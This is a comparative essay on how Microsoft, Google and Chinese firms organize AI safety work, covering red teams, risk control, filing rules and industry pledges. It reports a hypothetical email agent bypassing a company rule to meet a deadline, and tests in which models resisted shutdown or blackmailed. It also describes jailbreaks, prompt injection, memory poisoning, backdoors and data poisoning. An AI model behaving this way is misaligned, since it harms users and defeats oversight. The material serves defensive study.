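# AI safety inside security organizations: Microsoft, Google and Meta compared with China's technology giants

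## Security, integrity and alignment: three homes for AI safety work

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from an attacker, a user, a mistake or the system's own behaviour. Companies that build large AI models divide this work among their staff in different ways. Microsoft, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group in China, had large departments fighting hackers, fraud and forbidden content long before they had chatbots, and people from those departments took on much of the testing and protection of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic began as AI laboratories and set up research teams for alignment, the problem of making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

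Leaving model safety to the security department can hardly be enough alone to distinguish Chinese technology giants from American ones, because American giants did something similar. Whether a company has a separate alignment team may be a better distinction, but testing that requires looking carefully at what the different teams do.

### What each kind of team looks for

A security organization protects systems, accounts and users from deliberate attack. Its engineers attack systems to find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let an outsider make a system do what its owner never allowed. An AI red team does this to an AI system, acting as the adversary to find failures before others do. An attack convinces a security engineer when a colleague can repeat it. After the repair, the engineer wants to see the same attack and similar ones fail.

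Integrity teams developed at platform companies, where much of the trouble came from account holders who used the product's ordinary features to cheat, harass or manipulate other people. Chinese firms have similar units, called risk control (*fengkong*), which detect fraud, abuse and prohibited content in real time. Integrity staff write rules about permitted use, train classifiers to spot violations, review the hard cases and remove content or accounts. They rely on rates rather than single posts, measuring how much of the traffic breaks a rule, how much of that the classifier catches, and how many innocent users it flags by mistake.

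Alignment researchers look for failures that can occur without an attacker. They ask what a model tends to do when its instructions conflict or don't cover the situation, and whether training has given it goals that nobody intended. They build situations that give the model an incentive to misbehave, change one detail at a time, read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and alter the training to see whether the tendency goes away. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), an AI governance report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely in tests than in realistic settings. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence for an alignment researcher than for a security engineer.

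In the same report, CAICT argues that conventional security's fixed defences work against known vulnerabilities but not against a model's own misjudgment, a failure of value alignment or a loss of control, because neither later patches nor a fixed standard can contain those problems. The think tank recommends a management framework for the whole life of a model, but it does not call for separate alignment teams.

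### One leaked folder, three causes

An email agent is a language model with access to a user's mailbox and files that reads messages, plans a few steps and sends replies on its own. If one forwards a folder of personnel files to an address outside the company, the log shows one message with attachments, and that entry would look the same whatever the cause.

Suppose an outsider had sent the user an ordinary invoice containing an instruction for the agent to forward the folder, written in white text on a white background. This is prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material a model reads to make it act against its user or operator. The security team is responsible for the case. Its engineers would recreate the malicious invoice, confirm that the agent follows the instruction, and then try the same attack in a calendar invitation and a web page. Most of the fixes are outside the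 model. The engineers could remove the agent's permission to send attachments to new addresses, or make it ask the user first. They would close the case once the attacks stopped working, or worked so rarely that the company could accept the remaining risk.

Now suppose the invoice was harmless and the user told the agent to send the files to someone who meant to blackmail a colleague. This is misuse, because no outsider broke in and the agent did what its user asked. It belongs to the integrity team, who would suspend the account, look for other accounts with the same pattern and write a rule or a classifier for such requests. They would probably also ask the people who train the model to teach it to refuse. Afterwards, they would worry that the new classifier was blocking a payroll clerk who sends personnel files all day for good reasons.

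The remaining possibility involves no hidden text and no ill will. The user asked the agent to get a background check finished by Friday. The firm doing the check kept sending questions, and the agent forwarded the whole folder because that would end the questions fastest, although the company's rule against sharing such files was in its context. If the agent had confused two addresses, the product's testers would handle it as an ordinary error. An agent that bypasses a rule to finish its task is a case for the alignment team. Researchers would rerun the task with a later deadline, with a firmer rule, and without any sign that somebody was watching. They would also try unrelated tasks to see how widely the behavior occurs. After retraining the agent, they would still have to find out whether the tendency was gone or had only shifted to situations their tests did not cover.

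Experimenters have seen behaviour of this general sort. In two of the cases CAICT lists, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs of a Palisade Research experiment, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs when it faced shutdown in a staged scenario. Both models date from 2025, and both situations were contrived. The results show that a model can act this way, but they are very weak evidence of how often an agent would do so in ordinary use.

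Blocking attachments to unknown addresses stops the outsider, the blackmailer's accomplice and the overeager agent alike, which is a good reason to give agents few permissions. A security engineer could therefore object that the division between teams hardly matters. But the block does not change the agent's habit, and next time the agent might put the folder on a shared drive and send a link. The teams' work also overlaps in practice. A red team can find a misaligned model while looking for something else, and training a model to refuse helps all the teams.

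### *Anquan*

Chinese team names give little indication of which kind of work a team does, because the word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". A unit called 人工智能安全部 could correctly be translated as either the "AI safety department" or the "AI security department", though an English reader might expect alignment researchers in the first and penetration testers in the second. Chinese also has more specific terms, including 网络安全 (cybersecurity), 数据安全 (data security) and 内容安全 (content control).

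Official translators have not settled on whether to write "safety" or "security" in English. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, notes that the English text of a major Communist Party meeting in July 2024 called for oversight to ensure the "safety" of AI, where some earlier documents had "security". The ChinAI newsletter's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses both words to translate the title of the CAICT report.

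In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so CAICT had to leave the new name in English in its report to show what had changed.

### Filing and assessment before launch

Chinese law is fairly definite about what *anquan* requires of anyone who wants to launch a chatbot. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI services of July 2023, developers must register publicly available chatbots and image generators with the government, a step that Chinese officials call filing (备案). As Concordia AI described the procedure at the end of 2024, it resembles a licensing regime. The developer carries out a security assessment, which includes running the model against a bank of test questions. The internet regulator gets access to the model before launch and checks its performance. The provincial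 and national offices must both approve. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024, which brought the total to 302.

A standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 lists 31 risks that the questions are meant to cover, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refresh it at least once a month, and it also regulates how training data is filtered and labelled. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list, though some of the other risks match international standards. Colville concludes that Western readers should not take "AI safety" in a Chinese document to mean what Anthropic means by it. Judging by this list, he is right, at least about the part of *anquan* that the state enforces. The wider Chinese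 discussion includes other risks. An earlier technical document from the same standards process, published in February 2024, mentioned deceptiveness and self-replication as long-term risks, according to Concordia AI.

A company that must pass such a test before opening its service to the public needs people who know what content is forbidden and can measure how much of it gets through. Integrity and risk control units already employ such people. This alone doesn't show how much of the difference between Chinese and American companies the test requirement explains.

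### What seventeen companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies also made promises about how they would organize themselves. They signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a voluntary pledge from the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works with CAICT. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Ant Group, ByteDance (through its cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine) and the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax.

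The first of the pledge's six parts concerns teams. In the English version, the companies undertake to "establish safety teams or organizational structures", to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security, and to have specialized teams assess risk. In the second part, they promise to red-team models before releasing or updating them. Because the first part says "or", a committee that meets occasionally would count as an organizational structure. The text doesn't specify where in the company a team should be, how large it should be or whether it should be independent of the product it assesses, so an existing security department that took on this task would satisfy it.

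The second edition of the pledge came out in July 2025 as CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of Chinese research institutions with government backing. The English text changed "safety teams" to "security and safety teams". The Chinese term is 安全团队, and 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either security or safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on the Shanghai conference where the new version appeared, the first five commitments had not changed. The translator had therefore rendered both meanings of *anquan*, and the companies had not promised a second kind of team.

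The sixth commitment, on frontier research, changed. In the 2024 version, the signatories committed to assessing bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents. This was the closest the pledge came to addressing misalignment, meaning harm from a model's own goals or tendencies. The 2025 version drops the phrase and adds language about abuse of AI systems in high-risk settings, which is misuse. The companies' pledge therefore covers less of misalignment than it did. The deletion doesn't show that Chinese institutions had lost interest in the problem, since CAICT wrote extensively about deception and resistance to shutdown a few months later. The 2025 version also adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

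Both editions of the Chinese pledge also lack a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot sufficiently mitigate. Sixteen companies made that promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the summary in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared the Chinese pledge with the Seoul commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He found strong similarities, sometimes down to identical language. The main difference he saw was that the Seoul text centres on red lines, which are thresholds of risk with agreed steps for a company that reaches them.

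Five more companies signed the commitments in 2025, bringing the total to 22, and CAICT counts 18 that have disclosed how they carry out the commitments. Concordia AI reviewed the disclosure website and found summaries of 43 common practices, which it judged too generic to give much insight into any one company.

### Four questions

A promise to have an *anquan* team leaves nearly everything open, and so, for that matter, does an English job title with "safety" in it. Four plainer questions apply to every company in the same form:

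- Who tests a model before release?
- Who shapes its behaviour in training?
- Who studies whether it might pursue goals of its own?
- Who has release authority, the power to delay or stop a launch?

The question about training is easy to confuse with the one about misalignment. CAICT uses the term "*anquan* alignment" (安全对齐) for fine-tuning a model on approved questions and answers, and for training it on pairs of safe and unsafe replies so that it learns to prefer the safe ones. People can shape a model's behaviour very well this way without ever asking whether it has acquired a goal. They can also use the same techniques with any idea of what is safe. Colville asked three Chinese models a question about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock reply about the government's good work and named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some and also praised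 the government. The DeepSeek answer came through an outside provider, so a filter in DeepSeek's own app cannot explain it, and training probably does. One question to three models is a tiny sample, but the result looks very much like alignment techniques being used to enforce a content rule.

Release authority is the hardest of the four to see from outside. CAICT describes the usual difficulty as a small department being unable to move a big group. It reports that in large firms AI *anquan* usually sits under one business department, while decisions about AI systems also involve the IT, research, legal and compliance departments. Such a department might test every model without blocking any releases. In China the state holds part of the release authority, because a public service cannot launch until the regulator approves its filing.

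Published organization charts are weak evidence of how companies handle AI safety. A chart shows names and reporting lines on a single day, and technology companies reorganize often. It does not show how much influence a team has. A company with no alignment team on its chart may still have researchers studying misalignment within a general model team. Chinese companies often publish no chart. Concordia AI left companies' internal safety practices out of its review of 2024 because the companies disclosed so little, and examined public commitments and leaders' statements instead.

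Western disclosure has large gaps as well. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored sixteen companies on whether their public conduct matched promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17%. Some of these companies have among the largest security departments in the world, so the low score probably reflects a reluctance to describe their defenses publicly rather than weak protection. The study could not credit measures that companies kept private.

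Research papers are somewhat better evidence because they have authors and dates. Concordia AI counted Chinese groups with at least one researcher who had been the anchor author of three or more papers on frontier AI safety. Between May and December 2024, the number of groups rose from 11 to 24, and the number of private company laboratories among them rose from two to five. These counts give some indication of who studies misalignment and related problems, but they miss unpublished work. The best evidence of who has authority over releases would be a case in which a named person or committee at the company held back a launch.

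## Microsoft: a security red team that took on responsible AI

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and staffed it with cybersecurity experts. Microsoft already had red teams that attacked its ordinary software, and the new one was meant to do the same to machine-learning systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is an insider account of the team's work. At first the team tested mainly for conventional vulnerabilities and evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input just enough that a classifier misclassifies it.

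In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, a commentary of April 2025, Siva Kumar recalls getting access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out and finding that the tools, procedures and catalogue of failures the team had built in those years were no longer any use. The testers used to imitate state-sponsored hackers, but he says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that they now also play "a teenager with a potty mouth", since people with no special skill can get a chatbot to misbehave.

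A good part of the red team's competence in responsible AI, Microsoft's name for its work on fairness, harmful content and similar problems, came from outside the security organization. Forough Poursabzi, from Microsoft's AI ethics group Aether, was already leading researchers who studied whether generative models could do harm without anyone breaking into them. According to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a company feature from July 2024, Poursabzi's group and the security team joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. By 2026 the team also had a psychologist and a bioweapons expert.

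Before Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing it. Microsoft wrote later that year that their findings guided the measurements and safeguards in the product, and that the company had committed to independent red teaming of all high-risk AI systems before deployment. In 2021 the red team worked mostly on application security. Since then it has devoted a growing share of its operations to looking for harmful content and, more recently, psychosocial harm. Testers play a user who has lost a loved one or talks about self-harm, and judge a chatbot's replies against guidelines they have been drafting with psychologists, sociologists and doctors.

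The team calls harmful content a "safety" impact and data theft a "security" impact. Its examples of harmful content are hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse material. Microsoft's policy for its most advanced models uses a broader idea of safety that also includes loss of control.

### Leadership and reporting line

Siva Kumar still led the team in June 2026, with Pete Bryan as technical lead, and Microsoft has named Tori Westerhoff as a principal director. It is unclear whom the team reports to. In an article on promotions in Microsoft's security department, SecurityWeek reported that the "red teams" report directly to Igor Tsyganskiy, the chief information security officer. That may not include the AI Red Team, because CSO Online describes it as separate from the conventional red team, though the two increasingly work together.

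Hayete Gallot replaced Charlie Bell as head of Microsoft's security business in February 2026. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, feared that Microsoft now cared less about making secure products than about selling security products. Whether this affects the AI Red Team depends on the same reporting line, which its leaders leave out of their accounts. They do say that the team is separate from the product groups that build the technology.

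### One operation, step by step

The team describes every operation with the same elements. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the testers imitate. *Tactics* are the stages of an attack, which the team breaks into techniques and procedures. The *weakness* is whatever lets the attack succeed, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

In one operation, the system was a state-of-the-art language model and the actor was a scammer who wanted it to talk to victims. The testers' first tactic was to get access through the interface that any developer would use. Their second was to evade the model's defences with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse. The prompt assured the model that no user would be harmed, and included the scam's aim and some persuasion techniques.

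Once the model had accepted the task, the team connected its output to a speech generator with an adjustable tone of voice and its input to speech-to-text software, so that a victim could have a spoken conversation with it. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as a person losing money or having their identity stolen. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not report how many people it persuaded. The operation shows that a scammer could assemble such a system from available parts, but not how well it would work.

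The fix was clearer in another operation, where a video-processing application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server send requests into the company's internal network. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. An engineer who learns that FFmpeg is outdated knows exactly what to repair, but if the problem is insufficient safety training, the people who train the model still have to work out what to change.

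The scheme doesn't assume bad intent. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team played an average user, asked for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when a model produces it for an innocent user than for a malicious one. This departs from security work, which normally involves an attacker, but the actor in the scheme is still always a person.

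### What the team learned from more than 80 operations

By October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the targets were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants). About three quarters of the targets were therefore products built around a model.

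That mix helps to explain the team's advice to attack the whole system. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. With another injection they got the model to write a script that called those functions, then ran it and extracted private user data. A tester who checked only the model, or only the surrounding software, would probably have missed this attack. The team also found that simple tricks often work as well as mathematically optimized attacks, which usually need full access to the model.

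Another lesson is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of test questions, which makes them easy to compare but covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teamers look for new kinds of harm, and their findings can become new benchmarks. At Microsoft, partner teams run the benchmarks. The question banks that Chinese developers must keep for their filings are also benchmarks, so a company could pass those tests every month without doing any of the open-ended red teaming that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

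The team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. For Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, the red team attacked and the developers made repairs over several rounds, which the paper calls break-fix cycles. The red team's findings influenced how the models behaved, but the developers did the training.

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed red teaming across the industry and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Microsoft's testers make no such claim. They write that the work will never be complete and that its purpose is to raise the cost of attacks, ideally above what the attacker could gain.

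### What PyRIT automates

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is the team's open-source software for running attacks in bulk. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to steal a car, for example, a tester sets that as the objective and chooses some opening prompts. PyRIT can have a language model write variations on the prompts, and it can convert them into other forms such as base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Larger models can often read base64, but a small model may not understand it.

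The software then sends the prompts to the chatbot. It can also run published attack strategies, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and works up to the forbidden one over several turns. A scorer, which may be another language model, judges whether the reply meets the objective. Testers repeat each attack because it might succeed once in a hundred attempts or ninety times, and they would learn very little from trying it once.

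People still choose what to look for. Automated scoring works for simple cases such as hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they bring in specialists. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) later said that the company's Sociotechnical Alignment Center had found serious validity problems in common red-teaming metrics and in using one model to judge another. An attack success rate from a tool like PyRIT can therefore look more exact than it is.

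Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a newer tool, RAMPART, that turns the red team's findings into repeatable tests. Developers can rerun them whenever a product changes, without waiting for another red team operation.

### Who measures, who sets policy and who approves a release

In Ray's account from 2024, the red team passes each issue it finds to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which assesses how serious a threat it is before other groups deal with it. The Office of Responsible AI helps the red team define categories of harm under the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for AI products. It also works with product teams on sensitive uses, meaning systems that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, injure people or restrict human rights. A Responsible AI Council under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer,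 Kevin Scott, sits above these units, with quarterly oversight meetings.

The red team tests only a small part of what Microsoft launches. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025, while the company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods don't match exactly, and one operation can cover several products, but for most launches the testing must come from the product teams and the central measurement tools.

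Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account, shows how the units divide the work. The sensitive-uses reviewers and the red team together identified jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content, and poor accuracy or robustness as the main risks. The developers then ran their own evaluations and added safeguards. Cowork must ask the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

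Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a separate procedure for the most capable models. It is the company's frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. Staff benchmark general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, during training and again before deployment. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, which includes adversarial testing and a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. If a rating is high or critical, the developers must reduce the risk to medium or below.

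The executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", then decide on release after receiving the test results and a recommendation. The framework doesn't name the AI Red Team among the people who decide. Microsoft does promise in it to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, a commitment missing from the Chinese industry pledges. Because the officers can delegate, it is hard to know who would order a pause. The release case studies in Microsoft's transparency report all end in a launch, although several products went to a restricted group first. They show that reviewers can slow a release and attach conditions to it, but not that anyone has stopped one.

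OpenAI once had a part in these decisions too. In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board that would review the two companies' frontier models before release. The 2026 framework doesn't mention the board, so it is unclear whether the board still has a role.

### Agents, false memories and backdoors

In 2025 and 2026 the red team expanded its work on agents and on behaviour that ordinary tests may not reveal. The transparency report mentions memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an assistant to remember something false. For example, an assistant that has stored the wrong bank details for a supplier could repeat them weeks later to a user who never saw the original attack. The report also mentions detecting backdoors in open-weight language models, whose files anyone can download. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular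 trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the person who planted the backdoor wanted.

Memory poisoning is a security problem. Backdoor detection is closer to alignment research, because the tester has to find a disposition that the model does not normally show. The same techniques might well help find a goal that a model had acquired by accident. But someone plants a backdoor deliberately, so the tester is checking whether the model was tampered with. An alignment researcher would also have to check whether ordinary training had produced a similar disposition. On this evidence, the work is security research that an alignment team could use.

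Microsoft has also trained its engineers to examine agents for risks such as tool misuse, excessive permissions and interference between agents, some of which can arise without an attacker. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the subject. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed how to probe models for deception and self-replication as an open question. CSO Online wrote in June 2026 that many AI red teams are now responsible for questions about autonomous behaviour, but this does not show what Microsoft's team has found.

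Microsoft says its Sociotechnical Alignment Center studies whether tests of generative AI measure what they are meant to measure. An alignment team needs that work too, but by this description the center is not the missing alignment team its name suggests.

### Facets of the same coin

Siva Kumar told Ray that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin", and that one team should check a system for all its risks before it reaches a customer. His case is strong for attacks. His testers have seen jailbreaks, which people tend to think of as a way to get forbidden text, help an attacker delete tables from a database. Agents mix the categories further because a model that accepts a bad instruction can now act on it. Two separate teams might each find half of such an attack and consider it minor.

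The joint team also finds harm to innocent users, which a traditional security team would probably not look for. But Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the worst failures require technical or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce. In July 2026 the company announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. Adding specialists can fill such gaps in knowledge without any change in method.

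A model's own tendencies are harder to fit into Microsoft's scheme. The scheme could record the incident in which an email agent forwarded personnel files to get a background check finished, with an ordinary user as the actor and leaked data as the impact. The weakness would probably be "insufficient safety training", as it was for the scam. But the record would not show whether the agent had understood the rule and bypassed it, or what else it might do under a deadline. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with harmful replies in general, since testers have little insight into why a prompt worked or which other prompts would have the same effect.

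The team's goal of making attacks take more effort has the same limitation. It works against scammers and hackers, who will give up or go elsewhere if the effort isn't worth it, but it doesn't apply when nobody is attacking.

The red team already plays ordinary users, so it could also give agents long, boring tasks and see which rules they break. Such tests would be useful, but the team's job ends with the finding, and someone else would have to do the retraining and the long follow-up. A team that examines products just before they reach customers may also come too late for some problems. Microsoft's own transparency report says that agents make guardrails and monitoring against loss of control more important during pre-deployment testing as well. Siva Kumar's coin metaphor works for attackers and harmful content, but the part of safety that concerns a model's own goals needs a different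 kind of work.

### The superintelligence team

The people who train Microsoft's own frontier models could work on alignment, but until late 2025 the company's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and limited the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's products relied heavily on models from OpenAI, whose teams were responsible for aligning them. This may explain, at least as well as the red team's origin in security does, why alignment was a small part of Microsoft's earlier safety work.

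On 6 November 2025, after the two companies had renegotiated, Microsoft announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, led by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Microsoft AI's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other core researchers would shift their focus to the new team.

Suleyman talked about control from the start. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and the team was to put human control ahead of maximum capability. His founding essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, distinguishes containment (securing and controlling a system) from alignment (making it care enough about humans not to harm them). He argues that people would have to do both constantly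 and forever, because such a system would keep improving itself.

This is much closer to the concerns of an alignment researcher than anything in the red team's threat model, but it is only a statement of purpose. Microsoft's account of MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model that went into public preview in August 2026, is more practical. The model's developers concentrated on harmful content, cyber misuse and "agentic risks", a term broad enough to include misalignment but just as likely to appear in a security review.

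Microsoft added loss of control to its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2026. It defines the risk as a model's ability to undermine human control, for instance through deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The change log links the update to new rules in the European Union, New York and California, and Microsoft says in the transparency report that the changes do not reflect a shift in its operational policy. The framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, but none yet for loss of control, so the executives who approve releases have no agreed level of that risk at which they must refuse. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for loss of control before deployment and how much risk to accept.

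## Google: a security framework beside an alignment team

Google has a large security organization and a team of alignment researchers, and each has published a framework. The security organization uses the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which Google Cloud dates to June 2023. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Someone investigating a leak by an email agent would probably look for a different cause depending on which framework they started from.

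### Who works with SAIF

SAIF is a body of guidance, not a team like Microsoft's AI Red Team. Google calls it a "conceptual framework". In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Beanish write that SAIF is intended for security professionals, developers and data scientists, including those at other companies.

Several security teams inside Google apply the framework. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes four functions: red teaming, vulnerability management, detection and response, and threat intelligence. It compares this work to quality assurance in a factory, because these teams check whether the protections that other engineers built work.

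Evan Kotsovinos, vice president for privacy, safety and security, and Four Flynn, vice president of security for Google DeepMind, announced the second version, SAIF 2.0, in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SAIF therefore also has a sponsor inside the AI laboratory.

The SAIF documents explain how to protect AI systems in general, whereas Microsoft's account of its red team describes individual operations. The SAIF documents are therefore weaker evidence of what Google did to any particular model.

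### Six elements

Google gives SAIF six core elements, most of which extend ordinary security work to AI:

1. Expand strong security foundations to AI systems, adapting existing defences to new attacks.
2. Extend detection and response by monitoring what goes into and comes out of a model, and by studying attackers.
3. Automate defences, because attackers will probably use AI to increase their scale.
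4. Harmonize controls across platforms, so that all of a company's AI products get the best available protection.
5. Adapt controls through constant testing, red team exercises and feedback from incidents.
6. Assess the risks of the whole business process around an AI system, including where its data comes from.

For the first element, Google's example is SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field. Engineers learned to clean and limit such inputs, and Google suggests doing something similar against prompt injection. The comparison is useful but limited, because a well-built program can keep database commands apart from data, while a language model takes in instructions and data together as text. Google classes prompt injection as an inherent risk of AI models.

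The second element typically requires help from trust and safety and counter-abuse teams, which do integrity work. The fifth is closest to alignment because it includes fine-tuning models and updating their training data. But Google describes this as a way to improve the response to attacks and incidents, so the work starts after something has gone wrong.

### Fifteen risks and their controls

SAIF divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. For each of 15 risks, Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where the risk enters, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it.

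| Risk | What goes wrong | Where it arises | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker corrupts training data | Data, from collection to storage | Data cleaning, access controls, integrity checks |
| Unauthorized training data | Developers train on data they may not use | Data collection, processing and evaluation | Data selection and filtering |
| Model source tampering | An attacker alters code or weights | Code, training frameworks, weights | Access controls, integrity checks, inventories |
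| Excessive data handling | A company keeps or uses data beyond permitted limits | Data labelling and storage | Filtering, automatic deletion |
| Model exfiltration | A thief copies the model | Storage and serving systems | Hardened storage and serving |
| Model deployment tampering | An attacker changes a model in use | Serving systems | Secure-by-default tools |
| Denial of ML service | An attacker overloads the model | Application, sometimes the model | Rate limits, input filters |
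| Model reverse engineering | Someone reconstructs the model from its answers | Application | Rate limits |
| Insecure integrated component | An attacker exploits a plugin or connected program | Application and plugins | Repairs, strict permissions |
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions hidden in its input | Model | Input and output filters, training |
| Model evasion | An altered input makes the model misjudge it | Model | Training on varied data |
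| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data | Data, training and model | Data removal, testing, output filters |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model deduces private facts | Data, training and model | Data removal, testing, output filters |
| Insecure model output | The model produces something harmful | Model | Output checks |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something unintended | Application, through agents and plugins | Few permissions, output checks, human oversight |

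Curry and Beanish go through 24 controls, which also include assurance work such as red teaming and governance work such as staff training. SAIF divides responsibility between model creators, who train or fine-tune models, and model consumers, who build products with them.

About nine of the fifteen risks assume an attacker. Several others come from careless handling of data. Rogue actions are the only risk that may come from an agent's own planning.

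### One poisoned dataset

Suppose an insurer is fine-tuning a model to spot dishonest claims, using past claims it keeps in cloud storage. A fraudster with an employee's stolen password adds several thousand invented claims from one repair shop, all labeled honest. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* compares this kind of attack, called data poisoning, to modifying an application's logic, because the attacker changes what the finished system does.

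In this case the risk enters through storage, though poisoned records could also arrive before the insurer collects its data or while it processes it. Staff might notice the poisoning during filtering or evaluation. Otherwise, they may find out only after launch, when the model keeps approving that shop's claims.

The insurer could first restrict who can write to the training data, which would make a stolen password less useful. It could then apply training data sanitization, which, under SAIF, is the model creator's responsibility. Curry and Beanish describe automated checks that send an alert when the distribution of values shifts or the number of empty fields suddenly rises. Thousands of new claims from one shop would probably trigger such a check, but an attacker who added a few each week might avoid it.

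If the insurer had kept earlier versions of the dataset, its engineers could go back to a clean one. They could use an inventory to find which models had used the bad version, then retrain those. This remedy works because there are bad records to find and remove. Sanitization would not help if a model developed a similar blind spot from honest claims.

### What SAIF 2.0 adds for agents

Kotsovinos and Flynn set out three principles for agents. An agent must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must be carefully limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, May 2025) had laid some of the groundwork by identifying rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as the key risks.

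Google's *Focus on Agents* turns the principles into controls. A user should approve any action that changes the user's data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, and these should change with the task, so that an agent filling out a form shares only the information appropriate to that form. Developers should log the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning for later inspection.

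One of Google's examples shows why the log matters. An attacker hides a rule in a calendar invitation, and days later the agent opens the user's front door when the user says an unrelated word. Someone who looked only at the task in progress would find no reason for the door to open. Asking the user for approval should help too, although a user who has approved many harmless requests may well approve this one without reading it.

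### The Coalition for Secure AI

In September 2025 Google donated SAIF's risk map data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founding members include Anthropic, IBM and Nvidia. Google said it wanted to advance AI security across the industry. A shared list of risks makes sense because one agent may combine a model, a cloud service and plugins from three companies, each of which controls only part of the system.

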